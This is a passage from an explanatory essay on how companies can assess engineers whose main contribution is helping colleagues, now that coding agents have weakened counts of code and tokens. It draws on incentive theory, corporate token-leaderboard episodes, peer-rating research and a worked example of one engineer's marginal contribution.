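But the measure probably understates what deep expertise adds. The change to random order numbers passed all its tests, so a session that produced it could have counted as a verified success. Only someone who knew about the finance program would have stopped it. The ratings may also exaggerate the benefit of expertise at the lower end, because the user and the result were judged from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert when things go smoothly.

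Expertise at a task is also different from seniority. In Anthropic's example, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) describes the best recent source on how senior people use AI, a survey of more than 900 subscribers to an industry newsletter. Engineers at staff level and above, the ranks beyond senior engineer, were the biggest users of agents. According to *Staff+ engineers lead AI adoption at 63.5%*, which discusses the survey, 63.5% of them used agents, compared with 55% of all respondents. The newsletter's subscribers may be keener on new tools than other engineers are.

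Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of programmers up to the end of 2024, before coding agents were common. Less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced ones in 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

This evidence shows that many senior engineers use AI and that expertise helps them use it, but it doesn't show how well a senior engineer does without it. Comparing an engineer who doesn't use AI with colleagues who do wouldn't settle that, because they may differ in other ways. For instance, she may work on code that her employer doesn't let her share with outside AI services, or on problems that agents handle badly.

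An engineer who doesn't use AI tools might well gain less from them than the developers Demirer and colleagues followed, because those developers had chosen to adopt AI, and the people who expect to benefit most from a tool tend to adopt it first. But if she has never tried a current agent, her belief that it wouldn't help her is weak evidence, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed even after using it for months.

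## Why counts of code and AI use miss this work

Employers comparing engineers usually start with figures they already collect, such as counts of pull requests and tokens (the small units of text that AI models process). These figures leave out most of the help engineers give each other, and rewarding people for them can reduce that help.

### When only one task counts

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study a worker who divides their attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Time spent on one task is taken from the others, so when the employer rewards the measured tasks, the worker gives up more by doing the unmeasured ones.

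Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week between her own code and helping colleagues. Each hour of coding is worth one unit to the team. Her first hours of helping are worth much more than that, because she deals with the most important questions first, but the value of each further hour falls:

*team total = hours coding + 8 × √(hours helping)*

If she only codes, the team gets 40 units. It gets the most when she helps for 16 hours, because at that point one more hour of help would add about as much as an hour of code. The total is then 56 units, with 24 from her code and 32 from her help.

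Her manager can count the code she writes but not the help she gives. If she doesn't mind how she spends her time and there is no bonus, she will help for 16 hours when the manager asks her to. But if the manager pays even a small bonus for code, she earns more with every hour she moves from helping to coding, so she spends all 40 hours on code and the team's total drops to 40. Holmström and Milgrom prove that, assuming people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage when an unmeasured task is essential and competes for the same hours as measured work.

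Most engineers do care about their team, so a milder version is more realistic. Suppose she values the team's total for its own sake, and a bonus makes each hour of coding worth an extra *b* to her. One more hour of help adds about 4 ÷ √(hours helping), and she stops helping when this falls to 1 + *b*. That gives

*hours helping = (4 ÷ (1 + b))²*

| Bonus per hour of coding (invented) | Hours coding | Hours helping | Team total |
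|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 16 | 56 |
| ⅓ | 31 | 9 | 55 |
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 39 | 1 | 47 |

Each increase in the bonus raises the output her manager can see but lowers what the team gets, so a manager who looked only at her code would think the bonus was working.

The smallest bonus does little harm here, and it could be worth paying if it also got her to work harder. Coding regularly may also make it easier for an engineer to answer her colleagues' questions, and Holmström and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive if doing it makes the other one easier.

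Few companies pay engineers per pull request, but promotions, performance ratings and the fear of layoffs can have the same effect. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. An employer can reward it using whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the rewards for the work that competes with it. The 1991 paper also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A software team could have one engineer who codes and another who advises, but an adviser who stopped coding might gradually become less familiar with the system.

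### Why the team's total doesn't show who contributed

A manager could avoid the problem by rewarding the team's results as a whole, so that helping counts as much as coding. But nobody can work out each person's share from the total. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed people's incentives when only the joint result is visible.

Suppose five engineers split the value of their work equally. If one of them works an extra hour that produces one unit of value, she receives only a fifth of it and may decide the hour isn't worthwhile. She would feel the full effect of her work only if she received the whole unit. The same is true of the other four, so the team would have to pay out five units for every one it produced. Unequal shares don't solve this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the proof and explains the main obstacle, which is that nobody can tell who did less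 when output falls, so the only deterrent is to cut everyone's pay.

A company can discourage slacking by paying bonuses only if the team reaches its full target, since each engineer who slacks then risks her whole bonus. But the company then pays no bonuses when the team falls short, even if the cause was a customer cutting the budget.

The theory also assumes that nobody sees what individuals do, but teammates often see a good deal. Group rewards probably suit small teams best. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. But even in a team of five, a manager can't tell from a good quarter whether to promote the engineer who wrote most of the code or the one who advised her, which makes individual counts tempting.

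### What coding agents did to the old counts

Counts of code have never included the help someone gives teammates, which is why Tim Mackinnon scored zero. They gave a rough idea of someone's own output because each change took a person some work, but coding agents have weakened the link between the amount of code and the work a person did.

According to Holmström's lecture, a measure is worth adding only if it carries extra information about what the person did. As an invented example, suppose a manager thinks an engineer is equally likely to have worked hard or coasted last month, then sees that she submitted 20 pull requests. If hard-working engineers were four times as likely as coasting ones to reach 20, the manager can now be 80% sure that she worked hard. If agents help coasting engineers reach 20 too, so that hard-working ones are only 1.1 times as likely to do so, the manager can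 be only 52% sure. Any count loses value in this way as it becomes easier to produce.

AI probably distorts lines of code more than other counts. Demirer and colleagues found that agents increased lines of code far more than releases among the developers they followed. According to PPC Land, Amazon's head of human resources wrote 100,000 lines of code. A programmer writing 50 lines a day by hand would need about eight years for that, so she almost certainly had help from AI, and the number doesn't show how skilled a programmer she is.

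The number of commits depends on how often an agent saves its work, so the same change can produce one commit or twenty. An engineer can have an agent split a change into five pull requests. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied doubled their pull requests when told to, but the count couldn't show whether customers got twice as much.

Story points have a different problem, because teams set them by estimating how much work a story will take. If a story worth eight points now takes an afternoon, the team can either keep its old estimates, which raises everyone's score, or lower them, which means this year's scores can't be compared with last year's.

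Agents can also make an existing reward more harmful without anyone changing it. In the 40-hour example, suppose the manager pays a bonus per pull request equal to ⅓ of a unit per hour of coding. If agents triple the number of pull requests she submits in an hour without making that hour more valuable to the team, the same bonus is now worth a full unit per hour. She cuts the time she spends helping from nine hours to four, and the team's total falls from 55 to 52. Part of this shift would be sensible if agents also made her coding more valuable, but Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in finished tasks to match the extra pull requests.

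Some of the best advice lowers all of these counts. An engineer who talks colleagues out of a bad design prevents the lines of code, commits and pull requests that would have gone into it.

A very low count can still be a reason to find out what someone does all day. North did roughly this when he invited the bank's manager to watch Mackinnon.

### Token leaderboards

In 2025 and 2026, several large companies began measuring how much their engineers used AI. They hoped this would get people to try the tools and find good uses for them. Some employees responded by "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible.

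Gergely, in *The Pulse*, part of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, says the first token leaderboard he knows of was Shopify's, in 2025. Farhan Thawar, the company's head of engineering, celebrated the heaviest users but also checked what they were doing. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also began cutting off access when someone's spending spiked, until that person confirmed the spending was intentional. This caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems. Thawar also found cost per token more useful to look at than total spending, because people with expensive tokens tended to be doing interesting, in-depth work.

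A Meta employee built Claudeonomics, a leaderboard that tracked AI token use by more than 85,000 staff and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Meta engineers told Gergely that the top users were producing throwaway work, and one said that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages.

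Microsoft has had a similar dashboard since January 2026. Some of its vice-presidents ranked in the top 20, although they rarely write code. One fairly new engineer there told Gergely that he inflated his numbers because he was afraid of seeming to use too little AI. He asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long, and had it build prototypes he planned to throw away. An engineer at Salesforce described a tool that showed each person's spending next to an expected minimum, at one point $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Colleagues looked up what others were spending and aimed slightly above the average.

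A version of the multitask model in Holmström's lecture fits this behaviour well. A worker can raise the measured number by doing useful work or by manipulating it, and the employer can't tell the two apart, so a stronger reward produces more of both. In one of his examples, managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. Wasting tokens is legal, but the employer still pays for them. Holmström also notes that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation. On a leaderboard, an engineer who shows a colleague a better way to use agents may be helping a rival overtake her.

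Employees can feel pressure to use AI even when their company says that use won't count. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Amazon told staff that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway. Mediaweek reports that one employee cheated on the company's leaderboard, KiroRank, after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. By contrast, Meta's head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and the company counted AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*.

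### Dropping the leaderboards

Claudeonomics closed in April 2026, two days after news of it broke. Meta told Fortune that the employee who built it chose to remove it, but Gergely writes that Meta abolished it. Its closure did not mean Meta stopped counting tokens, because the company also had a separate, official dashboard of software engineers' token use.

Amazon had dropped its KiroRank leaderboard by mid-June. The company said KiroRank had achieved its goal of getting people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Amazon also said the employees who created the leaderboard wanted to show how AI can speed up work and never meant to encourage use for its own sake. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* quotes a message from senior vice-president Dave Treadwell that supports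 the employees' suspicion. He asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and said the dashboard had added costs.

Cost also led other companies to limit token use. Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, and Meta and AT&T also introduced caps (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026). A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades*, 2026). At $200 per developer, a company with 20,000 developers would spend $4 million a month. Companies could introduce caps to control this spending without deciding whether token use had ever been a fair way to judge people.

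In guidance for its engineers in October, Amazon said it still expects AI to be central to software engineering but now warns that heavy use doesn't necessarily mean better work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) reports that Amazon considers token use and code activity useful signals, but that managers can add cost or complexity by turning them into targets.

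### The case for usage targets

Managers had a reasonable argument for these targets. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people are set in their ways and most won't try something new without an incentive, although he also thought Amazon's leaderboard sounded unhealthy. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* attributes such schemes to the expectation that heavy use will make employees skilled and comfortable with AI sooner, and that some of the thousands of people experimenting will find uses the whole company can adopt.

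The multitask model partly supports rewarding AI use, because learning a tool is another task that counts of output leave out. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to learn to use an agent well and then saves two hours a week. She breaks even after ten weeks, but her output in the first month will look worse than that of a colleague who didn't learn it. If her manager judges her by monthly output, a reward for using AI could offset that disadvantage.

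Some executives pointed to much larger gains. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. His estimate covers one exceptional engineer, who might have adopted the tools without a leaderboard. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 spent less than $250,000 on tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so it gains when companies follow his advice.

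The argument for usage targets is strongest for people who have barely tried the tools. Gergely thinks Shopify's leaderboard worked because developers in 2025 were still experimenting with weaker tools and needed a push. Once someone has learned to use an agent, a target mostly rewards them for using it where it doesn't help. Token counts also measure use rather than learning. A company could reasonably give everyone a few weeks to work with an agent and then stop counting tokens. None of these companies seems to have reported a comparison of teams with and without targets, so we don't know how much the targets helped people learn.

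Scott Wu, who runs the coding-agent company Cognition, told Fortune (2026) that tokenmaxxing was "directionally correct" but that companies should rank people by how much they produce. An engineer who mostly helps others would still rank low under that system.

An engineer's token count of zero is a good reason to ask whether she has tried a current agent, but it doesn't measure how much she helps her colleagues. Her help may even lower their counts. If she explains why the billing program waits eleven seconds, their agents don't have to search thousands of files for the reason, and a leaderboard would show this as a drop in AI use.

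### Who pays when help goes unrecorded

Helping colleagues reduces an engineer's own output, even when nobody records the help. The experienced engineers at the online retailer wrote fewer programs when they sat with the colleagues they taught, and a manager comparing program counts would have rated them lower for it.

The software engineer Tanya Reilly called this kind of work "glue work" in her 2019 talk *Being Glue*. It includes helping new colleagues settle in, noticing that two teams are building incompatible things, and making sure someone follows up on decisions. Reilly describes an engineer who does all of this and holds her project together. When the engineer asks for a promotion, her manager says she hasn't made enough of a technical contribution. Reilly points out that companies expect glue work from their most senior engineers but may hold it against junior ones, who can leave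 engineering as a result. Her example is a composite, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) tested who takes on work that benefits a group more than the person doing it. They gave groups of three students two minutes to find a volunteer to click a button. If nobody clicked, each person earned $1. If someone did, the volunteer earned $1.25 and the other two $2 each. Everyone was better off with a volunteer, but each person earned the most when someone else volunteered.

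In mixed groups, women volunteered about 48% more often than men. In single-sex groups, men and women volunteered at about the same rate. This suggests the difference came mostly from what people expected of each other, since men apparently held back when there were women who might volunteer.

In another version, a fourth participant could ask one member of the group to volunteer. Women received 44% more requests than men and agreed to 76% of them, compared with 51% for men. These figures imply that women took on the task at someone's request about twice as often as men.

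Volunteering in the experiment only meant clicking a button, which takes no skill, and the students would not have to work together afterwards. Engineers may also help because they enjoy it or expect help in return. Still, the experiment suggests that a company can't rely on volunteers to share this work fairly, and that women may do more of it than men in mixed teams. If promotions depend on code, this work will then also hurt women's chances of promotion more than men's.

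Coding agents can make this problem worse. In the invented comparison of two engineers, if only the one who mostly codes uses agents, and they make her two and a half times as fast, her own output goes from eight times the other engineer's to twenty times. The engineer who mostly pairs would also have a token count of zero, so a manager who added AI use to the review would have two figures that count against her and still none that measures her help.

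## How an organisation can assess the contribution

A manager assessing an engineer who mostly helps others needs evidence of that help as well as of the engineer's own code. SPACE and DORA, two well-known measurement schemes, cover more than the amount of code written, but both are more useful for describing teams than individuals.

### What SPACE and DORA cover

*The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, by Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, argues that no single number can capture how productive developers are. It proposes five dimensions, whose initials spell SPACE.

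| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How content and healthy developers are | A survey about burnout |
| Performance | Whether the software works and helps customers | Reliability, customers who stay |
| Activity | How much people do | Pull requests, reviews completed |
| Communication and collaboration | How well people share knowledge and work together | How long newcomers take to settle in |
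| Efficiency and flow | How smoothly work moves along | Waiting time, interruptions |

Forsgren and colleagues recommend choosing measures from at least three dimensions and including a survey. A team that already counts commits would learn little by adding pull requests and coding hours, because all three measure activity. Help to colleagues belongs mostly under communication and collaboration, where the suggested measures capture it only roughly. Forsgren and colleagues call mentoring and knowledge sharing "invisible" work and accept that it is hard to measure.

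They also advise companies to report only anonymous results for whole teams or groups, and note that some countries prohibit reporting on individual productivity. Such results can show that newcomers settle in quickly, but not which engineer taught them.

DORA, a research programme at Google, concentrates on how well a team gets changes into operation. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, describes five measures:

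- how long a change takes to go from a saved commit to the live system
- how often the team deploys, or puts a new version into operation
- how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment
- what share of deployments need immediate repair
- what share of deployments are unplanned responses to an incident

Delivery measures such as lead time describe a team rather than an individual, because many people contribute to a deployment. If an engineer's change takes five days to reach customers, she may have written it badly, or her reviewer may have been on holiday. Lead time is also measured only from when someone commits a change, so it doesn't capture a bad plan that she talks colleagues out of.

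Harvey says the DORA metrics work best for one application or service at a time, and warns against turning them into targets. Finster's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics* lists using them on individuals as a pitfall. They can still help assess an engineer indirectly, by showing how the team's delivery changes while she is away.

### Asking colleagues who helped them

The most direct way to find out who helps is to ask the people who needed help. Each quarter, every engineer answers the question "Who unblocked you this quarter, and how?" They name up to three people, describe what happened and link to the work, which gives the company a list of incidents it can check. For example, the developer who nearly shortened the eleven-second wait might write that a senior engineer told her who had dealt with the bank.

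Asking for incidents is safer than asking for scores, because scores depend heavily on who gives them. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of two groups of more than 2,000 managers each. Each manager had seven raters, including bosses, peers and subordinates. The raters' personal habits accounted for 62% of the variation in one group and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%.

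Averaging scores from several colleagues measures an engineer's performance more reliably than using one colleague's score. Suppose a quarter of the variation in one colleague's scores reflects performance, and the rest reflects that colleague's quirks and chance. If eight colleagues' quirks are unrelated, averaging their scores cuts the variation from quirks and chance to an eighth. Performance then accounts for 25 ÷ (25 + 75 ÷ 8), or about 73%, of the variation in the averages.

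Averaging ratings can't remove a bias that the raters share. *Collaborative Overload* (Cross, Rebele and Grant, 2016) cites an experiment in which a man who stayed late to help colleagues received ratings 14% higher than a woman who did the same. When neither helped, the woman's ratings were 12% lower than the man's. According to *The Temporal Rating of Emergency Non-Technical skills (TRENT) index*, peers also let one good or bad trait influence their view of everything else, and they avoid giving negative feedback.

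*Placing Peer Ratings in Context* (Dierdorff and Surface, 2007) examined peer ratings of the same people in three situations and found that the ratings varied with the situation as well as with performance. An engineer may therefore look better or worse on a calm project than she would in a crisis.

Researchers disagree about whether a company needs to ask people at different levels about an engineer's contribution. One group found that two peers rating the same person agreed no more than a peer and a boss did, but *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes this. Asking both juniors and seniors takes little extra effort, and they need different kinds of help.

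This research mostly concerns general ratings, and nobody seems to have tested whether accounts of specific incidents are more accurate. Such accounts also have weaknesses. People remember a dramatic rescue better than a quiet warning, and two friends can name each other every quarter. An engineer whose approval everyone needs will be credited with unblocking many people just for giving it. Someone therefore has to read the accounts, not just count how often each engineer is named.

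### Mapping who goes to whom

Another method is network analysis. An analyst takes messages, code reviews or survey answers, draws a line from each person who asked for help to the person they asked, and looks for people who have many lines or connect separate groups. This can reveal helpers their managers have overlooked.

Cross and colleagues studied more than 300 organisations and found that 3% to 5% of employees usually provided 20% to 35% of the collaboration that added value. When they showed leaders the names of the strongest collaborators, at least half the names typically surprised them. Only about half of the top collaborators were among those their company considered top performers, and roughly a fifth of the top performers didn't help others. These figures suggest that ordinary appraisals miss a lot of the help employees give each other. However, they cover many kinds of business,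 and the article doesn't explain how Cross and colleagues decided which collaboration added value.

An organisation can also ask colleagues whether they get enough of a person's time, because a map of requests doesn't distinguish a good adviser from a bottleneck. At one professional services firm, the two people in greatest demand were "Vernell", whom 95 colleagues went to, and "Sharon", whom 89 went to. Only 18% of Vernell's colleagues said they needed more of his time to meet their goals, compared with 40% of Sharon's. Cross and colleagues say that once this share passes about 25%, both the person and the group perform worse, and the person becomes more likely to quit.

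Activity records are also easy to inflate. An engineer can comment on every pull request, insist on joining every discussion, or answer in a public channel when a private message would do. Mackinnon, by contrast, would hardly appear on a map made from chat messages, because he helped people by sitting next to them.

### Recording decisions that changed

A decision log can help identify losses the team avoided, which neither method does well. When a design review changes a plan, someone records the original plan, the objection, who raised it, what the team did instead and how long the original would have taken to redo.

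For the online shop's random order numbers, the entry would say that the finance program finds new orders by looking for higher numbers, and who pointed this out. The team can check how the program works by reading it or running it on test orders. It is much harder to check how long the damage would have lasted, or whether someone else would have noticed in time.

An engineer can fill a log of review objections with trivial ones, or claim credit for one that others also raised. To prevent this, reviewers can submit their objections separately before they meet. This shows who spotted the fault without help, and stops people from revising their opinions afterwards. The log should also include objections the team rejected, so that an engineer who often predicts failures isn't credited only for the predictions that came true.

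### Comparing results with and without the engineer

When an engineer goes on leave or changes teams, a company can compare the team's results before and after, and use a similar team to allow for whatever else changed. Suppose her team usually finishes 20 tasks a month but finishes 17 while she is away, and the similar team drops from 20 to 19 over the same period. The estimated effect of her absence is then a loss of two tasks a month.

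If either team's monthly total often varies by three tasks for no obvious reason, a difference of two is very weak evidence. The studies of deaths among scientists and inventors could detect effects because they covered many people over several years. A company can observe only one engineer's absence for perhaps two weeks, during which colleagues can still use advice she gave before she left. She can also make her absence look more harmful by leaving work unexplained, and her manager can make it look harmless by picking a quiet month.

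New tools can also distort a comparison of a team's results with and without an experienced engineer. According to the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), AI mainly magnifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. If a well-run team gets better AI agents in the month she leaves, its results may improve even though it has lost her contribution. An absence is often more informative if colleagues list the questions they couldn't answer.

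Teaching takes longer to judge. The company can compare the later work of people an engineer has mentored with that of similar colleagues, looking at how often others undo their changes or how well they diagnose faults without AI. Each mentor has too few juniors for promotions to be a reliable measure. If half of all junior engineers earn promotion within two years, a mentor who makes no difference still has a 50% chance of seeing at least two of her three juniors promoted.

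Mentors can also make themselves look good by choosing promising juniors. Random assignment would prevent this, though a company might reasonably prefer to match people by the systems they work on. If it does, it has to compare each junior with others who started at a similar level.

### Putting the case to a panel

A panel of senior people from other teams can consider evidence that can't be expressed as one number. The engineer or her manager writes a case for promotion, attaches records of incidents and decisions, and names colleagues who can confirm them. The panel reads the case and decides whether to promote her.

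How people judge an engineer's contribution depends on what they think a good engineer is. For *What Makes A Great Software Engineer?* (2015), Li, Ko and Zhu interviewed 59 experienced engineers at Microsoft, asking each to describe what made a great engineer they had worked with stand out. They identified 53 attributes in the answers, 17 of which concerned dealings with teammates, such as mentoring, honesty and making it safe for others to learn from mistakes. All the interviewees worked in the Seattle area and only three were women. The interviews couldn't show which attributes mattered most.

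*What distinguishes great software engineers?* (Li, Ko and Begel, 2019) followed this up with a survey of 1,926 Microsoft engineers, covering 54 attributes. Attention to the details of code came first, and 63% said nobody could be a great developer without it. Mentoring came sixth from the bottom, so a panel of such engineers might well undervalue someone like Mackinnon.

The researchers asked survey respondents whether a developer could still be great *without* each attribute, not how much the attribute is worth to a team. For mentoring, the most common answer was that a developer could be great without it but that having it helped. The researchers also asked specifically about someone whose main job was developing software, which favours coding skill. Even so, getting the same results faster than others ranked in the bottom third. The researchers counted making decisions easier for others,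 or at least not making their jobs harder, among the five things that best distinguish great engineers.

The survey ran from late 2014 to early 2015, when careful code was evidence of a careful programmer. It also recorded opinions, and Li and colleagues say researchers still need ways to measure the attributes and test their effects.

A company can tell its panel in advance what to count. The glass manufacturer Corning gives its fellows a job and a laboratory for life. To become a fellow, a scientist or engineer must be the first author on a patent that brings in at least $100 million. Corning also considers whether candidates have been supporting authors on colleagues' patents. For software engineers, the equivalent of supporting authorship could be having helped improve two projects that other people led.

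Panels tend to favour people who write well or have an energetic manager. AI has made persuasive writing easier to produce, so a well-written case is now weaker evidence of what a candidate contributed. Panel members can speak to colleagues the candidate didn't choose, including someone whose plan she opposed, and write down their own verdicts before discussing the case. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* notes that researchers who distrust ratings have often suggested using production records instead, but those records miss much of what an engineer contributes when she mostly helps others.

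### A worked assessment

Ruth, a hypothetical senior engineer, submitted four pull requests last quarter and used no AI. Her nine teammates all use AI agents. Her company wants to estimate her marginal contribution from three sources. It measures the contribution in days of finished work by a typical teammate, and makes a low, a middle and a high estimate of each uncertain quantity.

The assessment starts with the records of pull requests and reviews. Two colleagues judge that a typical teammate would have needed 10 to 14 days for Ruth's four changes and two design documents. Forty changes waited for Ruth's review an average of two days longer than changes sent to other reviewers, or 80 days in all. The engineers who submitted them worked on other things while they waited, so they lost only about 0.05 to 0.2 days of work per day of waiting. Ruth also rejected some changes that other experts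 later found sound, which is gatekeeping (using the power to approve work to block changes without good reason). Rewriting those changes took two to six days.

The company then reviews the answers about who unblocked whom. Colleagues describe 25 incidents involving Ruth, but six are the same question about refunds, which she could have answered once in writing. The company counts those six as one, leaving 20. It asks the people she helped how much longer the work would have taken if they had only had help from their agents and other colleagues. They say half a day to a day and a half per incident. They also spent six days in total talking to Ruth or running agents for her.

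The decision log covers a full year, because big mistakes are rare. It lists four plans that the team changed after Ruth objected. Redoing them would have taken 240 days, an average of 60 per quarter. The company estimates a 40% chance that the team would have gone ahead with the plans without her, with a range of 10% to 70%.

| Days of finished work (invented) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
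| Own output | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Help to colleagues | +10 | +20 | +30 |
| Losses avoided | +6 | +24 | +42 |
| Colleagues' time with her or running agents for her | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Slow reviews | −16 | −8 | −4 |
| Rejecting sound changes | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| **Marginal contribution** | **−2** | **38** | **74** |

The range is wide, but Ruth's contribution would reach either end only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. A likely replacement would use agents, finish 40 days of work and take up 10 days of colleagues' time, for a net contribution of 30 days. On the middle estimates, Ruth contributes eight days more.

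The next table changes one estimate at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Estimate that changes | From | To | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bad plans would have gone ahead | 10% | 70% | 20 to 56 |
| Time saved per incident | 0.5 days | 1.5 days | 28 to 48 |
| Work lost per day of waiting | 0.2 days | 0.05 days | 30 to 42 |
| Own output | 10 days | 14 days | 36 to 40 |
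| Rewriting sound changes | 6 days | 2 days | 36 to 40 |

The estimate is uncertain mostly because we don't know what would have happened to the four plans. Ruth contributes more than the replacement only if the chance that they would have gone ahead is above about 27%. The company would learn much more by having reviewers submit their objections separately than by measuring her code more precisely. Suppose this shows that two other people usually attend and that each spots half of these faults without her. If their misses are independent, both would miss a quarter of the faults. The losses Ruth prevents would then fall to 15 days and her total to 29, about the same as the replacement's.

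The company should also give the plans to an AI reviewer. If the team would have used one anyway, Ruth deserves no credit for any fault that it also finds. If it found every fault she did, her total would be 14.

The assessment has no row for AI use because the effects are already included in the other rows. Ruth's output is lower than it might be with agents, and colleagues spend time running agents for her. She could try using agents for a few months to find out whether she would contribute more with them.

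### When the result is negative

With different evidence, the same method could show that Ruth takes more from the team than she adds. Suppose that 12 of the 20 incidents were approvals that only she could give. Those don't count as help, so only eight days remain in that row. Suppose also that other people had nearly always raised the same objections in design reviews. The chance that the bad plans would have gone ahead without her is then 10%, and the losses avoided are six days.

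Her reviews are also slower. Sixty changes waited five extra days each, and at a tenth of a day's work per day of waiting, that cost 30 days. Colleagues spent eight days rewriting sound changes that she had rejected. With 12 days of her own output and six days of colleagues' time, the total is

*12 + 8 + 6 − 6 − 30 − 8 = −18*

The team would currently get more done without Ruth, but the largest loss comes from a company rule that makes her the only approver. If a second engineer could approve the same changes and nobody had to wait for her, her total would rise to 12, which is positive but still well below the replacement's 30. The company should therefore change the rule before it judges Ruth, because she may have asked for a second approver years ago. It should also check how many serious faults her reviews caught, since she may be slow because she reads carefully.

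### Expertise or missing notes?

An engineer can be hard to replace just because she never wrote anything down. If Ruth writes down how refunds work, the team saves time, but her marginal contribution falls because the team would lose less if she left. If the company based pay on marginal contribution, she could earn more by keeping the answer to herself. To avoid rewarding this kind of knowledge hoarding, the company counted the six refund questions as one.

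A planned absence can help distinguish an engineer's expertise from access or facts that only that engineer has. Suppose Ruth takes two weeks off and colleagues list 20 questions they couldn't resolve without her. Eight concern systems that only she has permission to restart, so the company can give someone else access. Seven ask for facts she could write down in an afternoon, such as which bank rejects repeated payments. The last five concern new problems on which colleagues had the relevant facts but couldn't agree what to do, and only these suggest expertise that would be hard to replace.

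The company then gives Ruth time to write down the facts and hand over the permissions, and repeats the exercise six months later. If colleagues still have about five hard questions for her, all of them new, she is contributing judgement that her notes don't contain. If almost no questions remain, the team had mostly relied on her because the notes were missing. Her knowledge was still useful, but the company can now use it without her.

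An engineer who leaves no notes may not be hoarding knowledge. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, and a company that rewards only code gives people little reason to spend a day writing explanations. Her manager can judge better by what she does once she has time to share what she knows and gets credit for it. Explaining her reasons, bringing a colleague to meetings with finance and training a second approver all make the team less dependent on her. The manager has grounds for concern if the engineer keeps putting this off or insists that every decision go through her.

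### What AI changes about the evidence

When colleagues take their questions to AI, they leave fewer signs of who knows what. If Ruth's incidents drop from 20 to 10, her knowledge may be out of date, or agents may now be answering the easy questions. It is also possible that she put her knowledge in the context file and the agents are using it. She would then be helping more people than before, but none of them would think to name her.

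A company can test written knowledge more rigorously than spoken advice. It can have agents attempt the same tasks with and without Ruth's entry in the context file, as Zhu and colleagues did with a written rule about new code. Suppose the agents get 18 of 20 tasks right with her entry and eight without it. If they make 40 such changes a quarter and each fault takes half a day to repair, the entry saves 10 days of repairs a quarter. That saving is a reason to reward Ruth for writing the entry, but the company needn't fear losing it if she leaves, because the file will remain.

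An agent with access to messages, reviews and meeting transcripts could also help gather evidence. It could list who helped whom and link each incident to the work, so people wouldn't have to remember a whole quarter. It would miss unrecorded conversations, and it might count a confident but wrong answer as help. Once engineers knew about it, some would add phrases like "as I suggested" to their messages to get credit. The people who received the help should therefore confirm each incident before anyone uses it.

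A bigger problem with recording who answers questions is that the record also shows who asks them. A junior engineer who fears looking ignorant may then stop asking colleagues. If the company also reads conversations with AI tools, she may not ask them either, and the assessment would reduce the help it was supposed to measure.

Forsgren and colleagues suggest letting developers opt in to analysis of their own work. Ruth could have an agent search her own messages for incidents, check the list, and ask the people involved whether she may include the incidents in her case. The company could then find out what Ruth does without constantly monitoring its staff. This would miss helpful people who don't like promoting themselves, so the company would still need to ask colleagues the quarterly question.
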